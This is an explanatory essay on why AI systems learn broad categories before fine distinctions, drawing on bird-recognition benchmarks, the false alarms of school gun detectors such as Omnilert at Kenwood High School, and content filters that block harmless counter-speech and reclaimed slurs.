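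As a related check, Jian and Manning built a simple counter that records which words follow each verb, without learning categories. In its records, individual verbs of giving diverged from one another before the two classes separated, the opposite of what happened in GPT-2. Storing frequencies alone therefore doesn't produce the broad-before-fine order. But frequency could still help explain it, because a pattern shared by 35 verbs of giving occurs far more often than a pattern peculiar to one of them.

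More direct evidence comes from *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026), which studied how language models learn facts about categories, such as that airplanes are fast. A model with a flexible grasp of this fact should predict "fast" about as strongly after "red airplanes are" as after "airplanes are". It should predict "fast" less strongly after "airplanes with broken engines are", and less strongly still after "slow airplanes are". *LECAT* tested 199 such facts on 12 open models with 14 million to 32 billion parameters.

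The crude capability here is applying the fact to red airplanes, and it improved with model size, from 71% of cases for the smallest model to about 95% for some of the larger ones. The discriminating capability is recognising that a broken engine matters more than red paint, and every model stayed close to chance on that, at 45% to 58%. Larger models did worse on a third comparison. The smallest raised the probability of "fast" for airplanes with strong engines in 82% of cases, and the largest in only 50%. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the bare statement more firmly. The tests covered base models, which have had no further training as assistants, so the results may not apply to commercial chatbots.

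The frequency of a fact in the training data explained little of this. How often the category and the property occurred together, relative to chance, correlated only weakly with a model's score, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

They then trained small models from scratch on children's stories, into which they inserted invented facts such as that "pezzdens" are fast. The rate of insertion was the same each time, but the form of the statements varied:

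| Inserted statements | Fact carries over to irrelevant contexts | Helpful context strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 90% | 3% |
| Contexts that strengthen or weaken the fact | 35% | 62% |

A model trained only on the plain statement learned a rule that was almost insensitive to context. A model trained on the fact in varied circumstances was more sensitive to context but learned the basic rule less reliably. Inserting only unexplained exceptions nearly erased the rule, which then carried over just 17% of the time. A mixture of all the forms gave the best overall result, though even that model put the contexts in the expected order in only 51% of comparisons.

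The experiment used models of 68 million parameters and only two invented facts, so the percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a pure frequency explanation, because the amount of exposure was fixed. A weaker version fits better, in which networks learn the distinctions that their examples frequently require. On that view, more copies of the typical case won't teach a network to discriminate, and many unexplained exceptions may damage the crude capability.

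### What coarse training does well

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found a case where finer labels aren't better. They trained hundreds of image networks on the same photographs and varied the number of classes. To make the coarse labels, they took the main directions in which an existing network's internal representations vary and split the photographs in half along each one, so three splits give eight classes.

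They then compared the networks with about 12,000 people, who had looked at sets of three objects and picked the odd one out, for a total of 4.7 million judgments. Networks trained on just eight classes matched the resulting pattern of similarities better than networks trained on the usual 1,000, and better than well-known models trained on far more data. Even with about 1% of the photographs, networks trained on coarse labels came closer to people's judgments than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

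The choice of classes mattered. A network trained on eight classes, built by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoors or outdoors), also matched people's judgments better than the 1,000-class network did. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels, which reflect things like brightness and contrast, did badly.

This conflicts less with the cat and dog result than it seems to. The similarity judgments cover 1,854 kinds of object, including gorillas, engines and asparagus, so three objects picked at random will rarely include two closely related ones. To score well, a network mostly needs to keep animals, food and vehicles apart, which coarse training teaches. Hong and colleagues instead measured accuracy on images where the obvious cue is missing. A network can group objects into broad categories much as people do and still confuse two kinds of albatross.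 Mehta and Bonner say that fine recognition clearly requires further learning, and they suggest teaching broad classes first and adding finer ones later.

### From a training run to a product

This doesn't by itself explain why products arrive in a particular order. Companies generally release models only after training is finished. GPT-2's head start on classes of verbs lasted 50 steps out of 400,000, and a gap that short closes long before anyone outside the laboratory uses the model. Customers would notice the gap only if something kept the model weak at the fine distinction through the end of training.

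The research suggests several possible reasons why a network might miss a fine distinction. The labels may never require it, the category may be too small to stand out from the noise, or training may stop before the slower components have grown. The last possibility could also link successive models trained on the same data, like the OPT models, the smallest of which stopped at an early stage.

These causes all depend on choices about data, labels and budget, so a specialist bird recogniser can be years ahead of InternVL3 even if both networks learned "bird" first.

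## How much worse is image recognition at telling similar things apart?

On multiple-choice questions about birds, InternVL3's score fell from 99.76% for class to 61.18% for species within a genus. The questions come from FG-BMK, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from 13 existing image collections. It has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft, food, skin disease and other subjects.

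InternVL3's accuracy on true/false questions fell about as far, from 99.77% for class to 62.48% for species, so a longer list of options can't explain the fall. Guessing gets 50% at every level, and after the usual correction for chance, the two scores become 99.5% and 25%. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the fall either, because no score moved by as much as one percentage point when Yu and colleagues expanded the question templates to ten.

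The newest closed models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also did worse at each finer level. Yu and colleagues plot those results without printing the percentages, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and both companies have since released newer models. The study does give percentages for the features that separate one bird from another. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 47% to 61% on colours and from 72% to 86% on bill length, but fell from 49% to 47% on shapes. The newer model identified tail shape correctly only 23% of the time.

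### Thousands of species

Models do much worse when they have to name the species without a list to choose from. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) showed models 31,885 photographs of 3,442 bird species. GPT-5 got the species right 10.4% of the time and the genus 45.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.7% and 52.8%. The collection is deliberately hard. The researchers started from photographs that users of the nature website iNaturalist couldn't identify to species, then added clear photographs of every species in the same groups.

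These scores also show that mistakes cluster among close relatives. GPT-5 got the species wrong for 89.6% of the photographs. For about 35% of all the photographs, it chose a wrong species from the right genus, so roughly 39% of its mistakes stayed within the right genus. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the share is about 46%. A model that picked wrong species at random would land in the right genus less than 2% of the time, even for crows and ravens, a genus with 53 species. The gap therefore partly reflects a special difficulty with similar species, not just the merging of labels.

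Some photographs of birds don't show enough for anyone to identify the species. *RealBirdID* includes 3,253 of these, in which the bird is partly hidden, the image is poor, or the possible species differ mainly in their song. A careful system would abstain on these and answer the rest. Lawrence and colleagues scored 16 models on how well their confidence separated the unanswerable photographs from the answerable ones. The scores ranged from 39 to 53, where chance would give 50.

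*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten groups of organisms, including spiders and mosses. The table shows the average for 18 open models. The last column corrects for the score a system would get by always giving the most common answer.

| Rank | Average accuracy | Commonest answer every time | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
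| Phylum | 72.5% | 50.0% | 45% |
| Class | 54.5% | 10.0% | 49% |
| Order | 54.1% | 11.1% | 48% |
| Family | 38.2% | 6.0% | 34% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Species | 12.3% | 0.1% | 12% |

Half of the images show animals from a single phylum, which inflates the first score. After the correction, accuracy is about the same from phylum to order and falls only at the family level and below.

The evidence is mixed for Rayeed and colleagues' conclusion that larger models improve mostly at coarse ranks, such as class. InternVL3 gained about 19 percentage points at class and 6.5 at species when it grew from 8 to 38 billion parameters. But in relative terms it improved more at species, where its score rose by about half (from 12.4% to 18.9%), than at class, where it rose by just over a third. Qwen3-VL got worse at class and better at species as it grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

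The same study tested an even finer distinction, whether two photographs show the same individual animal. Results on easy pairs were a poor guide to results on hard ones. On zebras, a specialised matching program had a d′ of 2.06 when different animals looked different, and 0.73 when the researchers paired photographs without regard to appearance. When they chose different animals that looked alike, and photographs of the same animal that looked unlike each other, the program's d′ dropped to −0.97, which is worse than random guessing. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 general models also scored below zero.

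### Two complications

Poor images can lower accuracy about as much for broad categories as for fine ones. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested four small general models and a specialised one on clear photographs of 96 species and on pictures from camera traps, which wildlife researchers leave running in the field. Accuracy was between 9.6 and 26.6 percentage points lower on the camera-trap pictures, with similar losses at every taxonomic level. Many of those pictures probably show too little of the animal to identify it at any level.

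Models can also find it harder to give an object's broad name than its narrow one. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested models that match images to text, using 1,000 narrow labels and the 820 broader labels that cover them. The models recognised moderately specific concepts better than general ones. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) found a similar pattern in open models that answer questions. These models may recognise an anemone fish but fail to classify it as a vertebrate. They attribute this to the underlying language models, many of which lack information about standard biological classifications.

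This is consistent with the proof about merging labels, because the models answered the broad question separately. But a broad category in a taxonomy isn't always easy for a model to recognize. People write "clownfish" under a photograph far more often than "vertebrate", and a model that learns from captions will probably learn the words people use.

### Seeing a difference and naming it

When a model confuses two albatrosses, it may have processed the image poorly or failed to connect it to the right name. A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the photograph into a list of numbers called features, and a language model, which uses the features to write an answer. Researchers can test the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. They train the probe on labelled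 examples, but it is too simple to do much visual processing itself. If it tells the two birds apart well, the features must already contain the information that distinguishes them.

Yu and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers:

| Images | Model | Multiple choice | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in remote-sensing images, 27 types | Qwen3-VL | 71.34% | 96.03% |
| Skin disease, 48 categories | LLaVA-1.5 | 41.81% | 81.29% |
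| Birds, 200 species | InternVL3 | 61.18% | 69.41% |
| Ordinary photographs of aircraft, 100 variants | Qwen2.5-VL | 94.84% | 62.07% |

The probe chooses among all the categories, while the model chooses from a short list, so the first three rows are stronger evidence than they look. On birds, a probe picked the right one of 200 species more often than InternVL3 picked the right one from a few related species. Much of the information InternVL3 needed was in its features, but the model failed to use it.

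The probe has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples of each category. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) reports a comparison without that advantage. General models answered five-option questions about flowers, pets, food and everyday objects. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its own vision encoder, which can match images to labels directly, scored 86.7% without extra training. So a model can lose a distinction somewhere between its encoder and its answer.

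For ordinary photographs of aircraft, Yu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that the features are too weak. The scores in the last row don't establish this, because the number of options alone could produce the whole difference. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, every wrong option is equally confusable, and the evidence for each option follows a bell curve of the same width, then a system with a d′ of 2.85 would score about 94% on those questions and about 62% with 100 options.

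Better evidence comes from a specialised recogniser, which scored 95.40% on the same 100 variants. The photographs evidently contain enough information to tell the variants apart, but the general models' features capture less of it.

### Specialists and generalists

The specialised models were ahead on all five collections for which Yu and colleagues give a comparison:

| Images | General model tuned on the collection | Probe on a general model's features | Specialised model |
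|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.60% | 91.65% | 93.10% |
| Dogs | 86.49% | 90.50% | 97.30% |
| Cars | 90.55% | 94.30% | 97.10% |
| Food | 95.25% | 95.67% | 98.60% |
| Aircraft | 66.19% | 78.88% | 95.40% |

The tuned model is apparently LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, so a newer one might come closer to the specialised models. The specialised models' lead varies a lot, from about 3 points on food to 29 on aircraft. Of the five, birds are hardest for the specialised models, while aircraft are hardest for the tuned model. The difficulty of a distinction therefore depends on the system and its training, as well as on how similar the objects look.

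### How long the birds took

The bird collection in these tests is CUB-200-2011. According to Caltech, which hosts it, the collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 15 body parts. Early methods named the right species only 10% to 20% of the time on this collection and its smaller predecessor. By 2014, methods usually scored 55% to 65%.

*Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* (2014) raised the score to 75.7%. Its system located points on the bird's body, used them to line up parts of the image with standard poses, and passed each part through a neural network.

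The next jump in accuracy came from data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) reached 92.3% with generic recognition methods and web photographs, many of them wrongly labelled. It used none of the collection's own training labels, and the paper describes the result as nearly as good as that of human experts.

Other methods took years to catch up. A 2021 survey, *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, lists one method at 85.1% in 2016 and another at 88.5% in 2019. *End-to-end Learning of a Fisher Vector Encoding for Part Features* reported in 2020 that results on birds were still mostly just below 90%, while those on aircraft, cars and flowers had passed 95%. The specialised model that scored 93.10% dates from 2022. Progress then stalled, and two papers from 2025, *Beyond Frequency* and *H3Former*, both present 92.7% as an improvement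 on earlier work.

Reaching 92% therefore took about four years with web photographs and roughly a decade with most other methods. The collection contains only birds, so it can't show how much earlier the same systems could tell a bird from an insect. The later scores may also be slightly too high. Caltech warns that the test photographs may overlap with the images that many networks were first trained on.

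### What closes the gap

Training on fine-grained labels has the clearest effect. Before tuning, LLaVA-1.5 picked the right bird species from a short list 44.55% of the time. After training on images labelled by species, it named the species without a list 85.60% of the time. This fits the theory that networks neglect distinctions their training labels don't require.

Ordinary captions rarely require distinctions between similar things. One example from Yu and colleagues describes its subject only as "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle". When LLaVA learned to connect images to such captions, the accuracy of a probe on its bird features fell from 79.77% to 73.17%. Captions that named the species recovered about two percentage points of the loss, and long, detailed captions recovered less than one.

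Models need training examples of each rare category. On true/false questions, LLaVA's accuracy was nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others, which is well below chance. After Yu and colleagues tuned it on equal numbers of images per species, it did well on all of them. Its earlier training data had contained almost no images of these species, so Yu and colleagues think its uneven accuracy came largely from the language model.

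The case for attention to body parts is weaker. Many specialised recognisers use it, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it partly explains why those recognisers lead. But the 2015 web result was achieved with generic methods and was better than the results of part-based systems of its time. Rayeed and colleagues also found that Molmo 2, which was trained to point at objects, was the best of 18 models at identifying a marked part of a bird but only 15th at naming the bird. Identifying the parts evidently isn't enough if the model can't match them to a species.

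Ghosh and colleagues changed one component of a general model at a time, though they didn't test any of these three remedies directly. Four changes each added about five points: an initial round of training on captions, updating the language model during that training, a better language model, and a better vision encoder. Together they raised accuracy from 52.8% to 73.4%. Replacing web captions with detailed human ones made little difference, which agrees with the weak effect of long captions on LLaVA.

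The best model Ghosh and colleagues tested, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%. They attribute most of the remaining difference to the scale of its training, which used 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image), compared with a few hundred million in their own experiments. They lacked the resources to test this. Yu and colleagues found that scale alone did little for vision encoders, and that an encoder trained on 142 million selected images did at least as well as one trained on over 2 billion from the web. Both could be right if a larger training set helps mainly by including more rare categories and their names, but neither study shows that it does.

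Information from outside the image, such as where it was taken, can also help. When Lawrence and colleagues limited the possible answers to species that live in the area, the models' average score for accuracy and taxonomic detail rose from 57 to 88 out of 100.

Training a model on fine distinctions after its general tuning can damage its broader abilities. When Yu and colleagues did this to a version of InternVL, using fine-grained images, its score on questions about diagrams fell from 65.31% to 48.67%, and its score on questions about documents fell from 42.43% to 20.36%. When they mixed general and fine-grained examples equally in a single round of tuning, the model scored 65.02% on diagrams and 41.11% on documents, and did slightly better on birds than the version tuned in two steps.

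## Why are most alarms from an AI gun detector false?

A gun detector in a school examines almost nothing but harmless scenes, so most of its alarms will be false unless it almost never raises an alarm at one. A test of bird recognition doesn't have this problem, because every photograph shows one of the birds that the system has to name.

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, depends on three numbers:

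PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, or one minus the specificity. Suppose a school's cameras record a million separate views, 10 of which contain a gun, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It finds 9 of the 10 guns and also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 views, or about 1,000. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alarms are real, so the PPV is 0.9%.

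For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 9 false ones, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall about 110-fold, to 0.0009%. Yet on a test in which half the images contain guns, 99.9% of the original detector's alarms would be true. Accuracy is even less helpful, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 99.999% of the million views, compared with 99.9% for the original detector.

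A school could also raise the threshold until half the alarms were true. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has a d′ of about 4.4 and would then find about 5 of the guns instead of 9. To keep finding 9 with half the alarms true, it would need a d′ of about 5.6.

The false-alarm rate also doesn't show which harmless views set off the alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the million views show someone holding a phone, an umbrella or a snack much as they would hold a gun. A detector that flags all of these and no other harmless view also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or a specificity of 99.9%, even though it cannot discriminate between guns and these look-alikes. To make half its alarms true without missing more guns, it would have to stop flagging 991 of the 1,000 look-alikes.

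### Adding reviewers

An organisation can build a cascade instead of waiting for a better detector. Each stage checks only what the previous stage flagged. Suppose two people check the alarms in turn, and each passes on 95% of the real guns and 4% of the harmless scenes (both rates are invented).

| After this stage | Guns still flagged | Harmless scenes still flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
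|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| First reviewer | 8.6 | 40 | 18% |
| Second reviewer | 8.1 | 1.6 | 84% |

Together, the reviewers miss about one gun and remove nearly all the false alarms. They look at about 1,000 images instead of a million, which is why a crude detector can be useful as the first stage of a cascade.

The calculation assumes that an alarm stops when a reviewer rejects it and that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer misjudges exactly the same images as the first, the share of true alarms stays at 18%.

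### Baltimore County's alerts

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells software called Gun Detect that looks for firearms in footage from existing cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can pass them on to the schools' security personnel, and that school officials then decide whether to involve the police.

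Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the system in November 2025. According to Matthews, it found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification.

So for every 1,000 alerts that reached the school system, the software had flagged about 25,000 objects and Omnilert had dismissed about 24,000 of them. Fewer than 10 of the 1,000 alerts needed the police, which is fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts, so the actual totals are several times larger.

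The software is probably much more selective than the detector in the million-view example. The district said it had connected more than 7,000 cameras. If the software checked each one only once a minute over a seven-hour day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,900 flags a day, or more than half a million in a 180-day school year. Even after Omnilert dismissed 96% of those, staff would have received about 21,000 alerts a year, and the reported two-year total seems to be well below that. But real guns are so rare in schools that even with a false-alarm rate much lower than 0.1%, few of the alerts need the police.

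The students' lawsuit over the Kenwood incident alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figures don't quite establish this, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A principal may well want to know about a replica gun, even though it is a false alarm for a police officer with a drawn weapon.

The number of false positives depends heavily on how they are defined. Schools in Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in 2023 too, and their security director told The Baltimore Banner in October 2025 that they had had no false positives. He evidently doesn't count toy guns as false positives, because he also described contacting parents when the system flagged children who were playing with toy weapons.

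The inspector general's percentages also can't show the system's sensitivity, because alerts leave a record but guns that the software misses do not.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's gun detection software flagged an image of him, and the company's monitoring team reviewed it. A spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the team verified the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it to the school system within seconds.

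According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out for review at 7:04 pm. Two of the district's safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police department examined and cancelled it between 7:05 and 7:06.

At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Allen said police pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the chip bag.

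The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. The software mistook this hard negative for a gun, and Omnilert's human reviewers then missed the error.

Omnilert and Allen disagree about how much the object looked like a gun. The company's spokesperson said that it still looks like one to most people, even when they know that it isn't. Allen, who said that police showed him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reviewer should have caught the mistake.

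The first two stages of the cascade made the same error, but the district's reviewers, the third stage, caught it within about two minutes. The cascade had worked up to that point, but police came anyway because the original alert was still on the principal's phone.

According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. A user who zooms in on a phone could miss the message that reviewers had cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

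Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district says that principals and other staff receive alerts only for awareness, and that its central safety office decides whether to call the police. In practice, anyone with the alert could start a police response, so rejecting the alert at one stage didn't reliably prevent a response. If each of 15 recipients wrongly acted on one cancelled alert in 10,000, about 1.5 of every 1,000 cancelled alerts would still reach the police. That rate matters because fewer than 10 of every 1,000 forwarded alerts needed the police.

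The message also lost its uncertainty before it reached the first officer. Omnilert had sent an image of an object for somebody to assess, but the officer arrived expecting a person with a weapon.

The rules for principals may not have been clear. A district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should deal directly with central security staff. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year.

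The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists an alleged false alarm from Omnilert on November 7, 2025, at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Officers searched the school and found no weapon.

### What the lawsuit alleges

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the school board, the county and individual officials on November 17, 2026. No court has yet ruled on their claims. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that at least six police cars and eight officers responded, and that the officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. One officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports the allegation that officials introduced the technology without any protocols to protect students against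 false alerts.

The Lawyers’ Committee (2026), a civil rights organisation representing the students, also alleges that the system gave a 90% probability of a gun. That figure can be badly misleading where guns are rare. Suppose a detector learned from images of which half contained guns, and its scores are accurate for images like those. A score of 90% then means that a view with a gun is nine times as likely to produce that evidence as a view without one. If only one view in 100,000 contains a gun, the same evidence implies a probability of about one in 11,000. These accounts don't describe how Omnilert calculates its scores, so this may not be what happened at Kenwood.

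According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, the students want damages and an order barring the county from using this or comparable systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The order would not require a lower false-alarm rate. The committee separately recommends that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Both measures would have addressed the failure at Kenwood without any change to the software.

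### The gun at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He wounded another student and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert, under a district contract worth about $1 million, but the system raised no alarm for his gun.

The wounded student sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. According to Matthews, the student alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. He hasn't proved this in court.

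Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon hadn't been visible and that the system hadn't failed to recognise it. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert later told WPLN News that its system wasn't present in that part of the school because of the district's choice of cameras. In all three explanations, the problem arose before the software had to decide whether it was seeing a gun.

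If that is right, Antioch is poor evidence about how well the software recognises guns, and lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped. It does illustrate why a figure like "90% sensitivity" has to specify which guns it counts. If a detector finds 90% of the guns its cameras clearly show, but the cameras clearly show only 20% of the guns people bring into a school, it finds 18% of the guns brought in.

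The system did raise an alarm when armed police officers arrived. Omnilert mentions this in its defence, and it suggests that the software could recognise a visible gun. But the officers had come to help. A gun detector has no label for the intention of the person holding the gun, so even if it recognised guns perfectly, people would still have to judge who meant harm.

### Looking for hidden guns in Pennsylvania

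A detector that doesn't need to see the gun might avoid Antioch's problem. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested one from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that may indicate a concealed weapon.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a system that had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped the system would be 95% accurate, which could have made it the main security system, but the superintendent said the result was nowhere near that. The school switched the system off, will get its money back, and has kept its walk-through detectors.

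Even 95% would probably have been too low. If that figure meant that the system correctly cleared 95% of unarmed students, 1,000 arriving students would set off 50 false alarms every morning. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment. The company has no date for deployment, though the school is open to testing the technology again.

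Hempfield is a better example than Antioch of the crude version coming first. The sensors apparently responded to objects people carried, but after months of testing the system still couldn't tell weapons from school supplies. We can't tell from one pilot whether more training would fix this or whether the Wi-Fi signal contains too little information.

### The case for keeping the detectors

Omnilert and Baltimore County's school system both said that the technology had worked as intended at Kenwood. This is partly right, because a detector that rarely misses a visible gun will also flag some harmless objects, and the reviewers are there to dismiss those flags. Omnilert (2023) presented human verification as part of the product when it announced the Baltimore County contract, so it is fair to judge the software and the reviewers as one system. That system dismissed 96% of the flags. But Omnilert's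 reviewers also verified the image of Allen, so the company can't attribute that mistake to the software alone.

Sending alerts to many people at once also lets a principal lock doors sooner in a shooting. At Kenwood, waiting for the district's reviewers would have taken about two minutes. Charles County accepts that delay and sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director argued that principals aren't security experts and that limiting the recipients prevents miscommunication. A district could instead alert principals immediately but require central staff to confirm the threat before anyone calls the police, though this could slow the police response to a real gun.

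The inspector general found no bias in the Kenwood alert, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender. Allen and the other three students are Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part. A detector that doesn't take race as an input may still make more errors on images of some groups. Nobody has published a comparison of Omnilert's error rates across groups.

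The detectors do find some guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes a district whose AI system identified six real firearms. A Baltimore County councilman said that the schools and police had shown him cases in which Omnilert captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes. But neither account includes the number of false alarms. If the six guns came from 12 alarms, the PPV would be 50%, but if they came from 6,000, it would be 0.1%. Even 0.1% might be acceptable if each alarm only made a trained reviewer look at a picture, but not if each one sent armed police to a group of teenagers.

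## Why do content filters block harmless text?

Text filters constantly lack context they need, just as a camera image doesn't show what a person holding a gun intends to do. Whether a message is harmful often depends on who wrote it, whom it is aimed at, why they wrote it and whether they were quoting someone else, and the message may show none of this.

The sentence "You're such a queer" is abuse if a boy sends it to a classmate he is bullying. If the classmate copies it into a message to a teacher, it is a report of abuse. If a gay man sends it to his boyfriend, it is probably affectionate, because many gay people have reclaimed the former insult as a word for themselves. A filter that is given only these words has to treat all three messages alike, so it will misclassify at least one.

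Suppose 1,000 messages consist of exactly this sentence, and 400 are abuse, 500 are affectionate and 100 are reports. The filter can block them all, with 600 false alarms, or allow them all, with 400 misses. Better training won't help, because the messages are identical. The filter needs other information, such as the earlier messages in the conversation.

Many harmless messages do contain enough information to show that they are harmless, though. Anyone who reads "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" can tell that the writer objects to the insult. A better filter can avoid blocking that sentence, and recent filters mostly do.

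### From word lists to learned classifiers

The crudest content filter is a list of forbidden words. A program that searches for a string of letters will find "ass" in "classic" and "assess". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. Matching only whole words avoids these errors, but the filter still can't distinguish two meanings of the same word, as in "I had this queer feeling we were being watched".

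*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used that sentence as one of 3,728 tests for software that detects hate speech. SiftNinja, one of the commercial products tested, behaved much like a word list. It flagged only 9% of the hateful sentences, but half of those that contained slurs. It also flagged 20 of 30 sentences in which the slur had a harmless second meaning, and 66 of 81 in which the speaker had reclaimed it. SiftNinja therefore flagged a larger share of the harmless uses of slurs than of the hateful ones, though the tests may contain different mixtures of slurs.

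A classifier learns from labelled examples which words and combinations of words make a text likely to be hateful, and it also learns the labellers' mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) drew attention to one such problem, and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) cites that paper among the research showing that classifiers flag African American English too often. People who label a tweet without knowing its author lack the same context as the filter. If they mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for insults, the classifier will learn to treat the dialect itself as a warning sign.

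The training examples may also include too few harmless texts that resemble hate speech. In two collections of tweets that researchers often use for training, only 5% to 6% of the tweets are hateful. Most of the others presumably look nothing like hate speech, so a classifier can classify them correctly without learning to recognise a quotation or a denial.

### Separating hate from objections to it

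To find out which harmless text the software got wrong, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee said the system flagged people who quoted a hateful remark to criticise it. Such criticism is called counter-speech.

The researchers then wrote 18 tests with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". They kept a sentence only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its label. They also left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. HateCheck therefore mostly measures whether software uses the context in a sentence, not whether it can guess missing context.

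"HateCheck: Functional Tests for Hate Speech Detection Models" tested Perspective, a popular moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, in December 2020. Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful sentences but also flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its d′ is about 1.2, only slightly better than the prostate test's.

The table shows how often Perspective and two open language models flagged different kinds of harmless sentence. The language models' results come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over several definitions of hate speech.

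| Harmless sentences | Perspective, 2020 | Flan-T5, 2025 | Llama-3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote hate in order to condemn it | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Condemn hate by referring to it | 82% | 69% | 80% |
| Negate hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 96% | 22% | 37% |
| Use a reclaimed slur | 72% | 48% | 71% |
| Use a slur's harmless second meaning | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Insult an individual ("You make me sick") | 15% | 44% | 62% |
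| Contain harmless swearing | 2% | 26% | 6% |

In the swearing test, Perspective caught every hateful sentence and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones. Its results on reclaimed slurs depended on the word. It flagged all 51 sentences that used one of three slurs, but only 7 of the 30 that used "queer" or "bitch". We would expect this pattern if its training data contained some words in varied contexts and others almost entirely in abuse, although the test can't confirm that.

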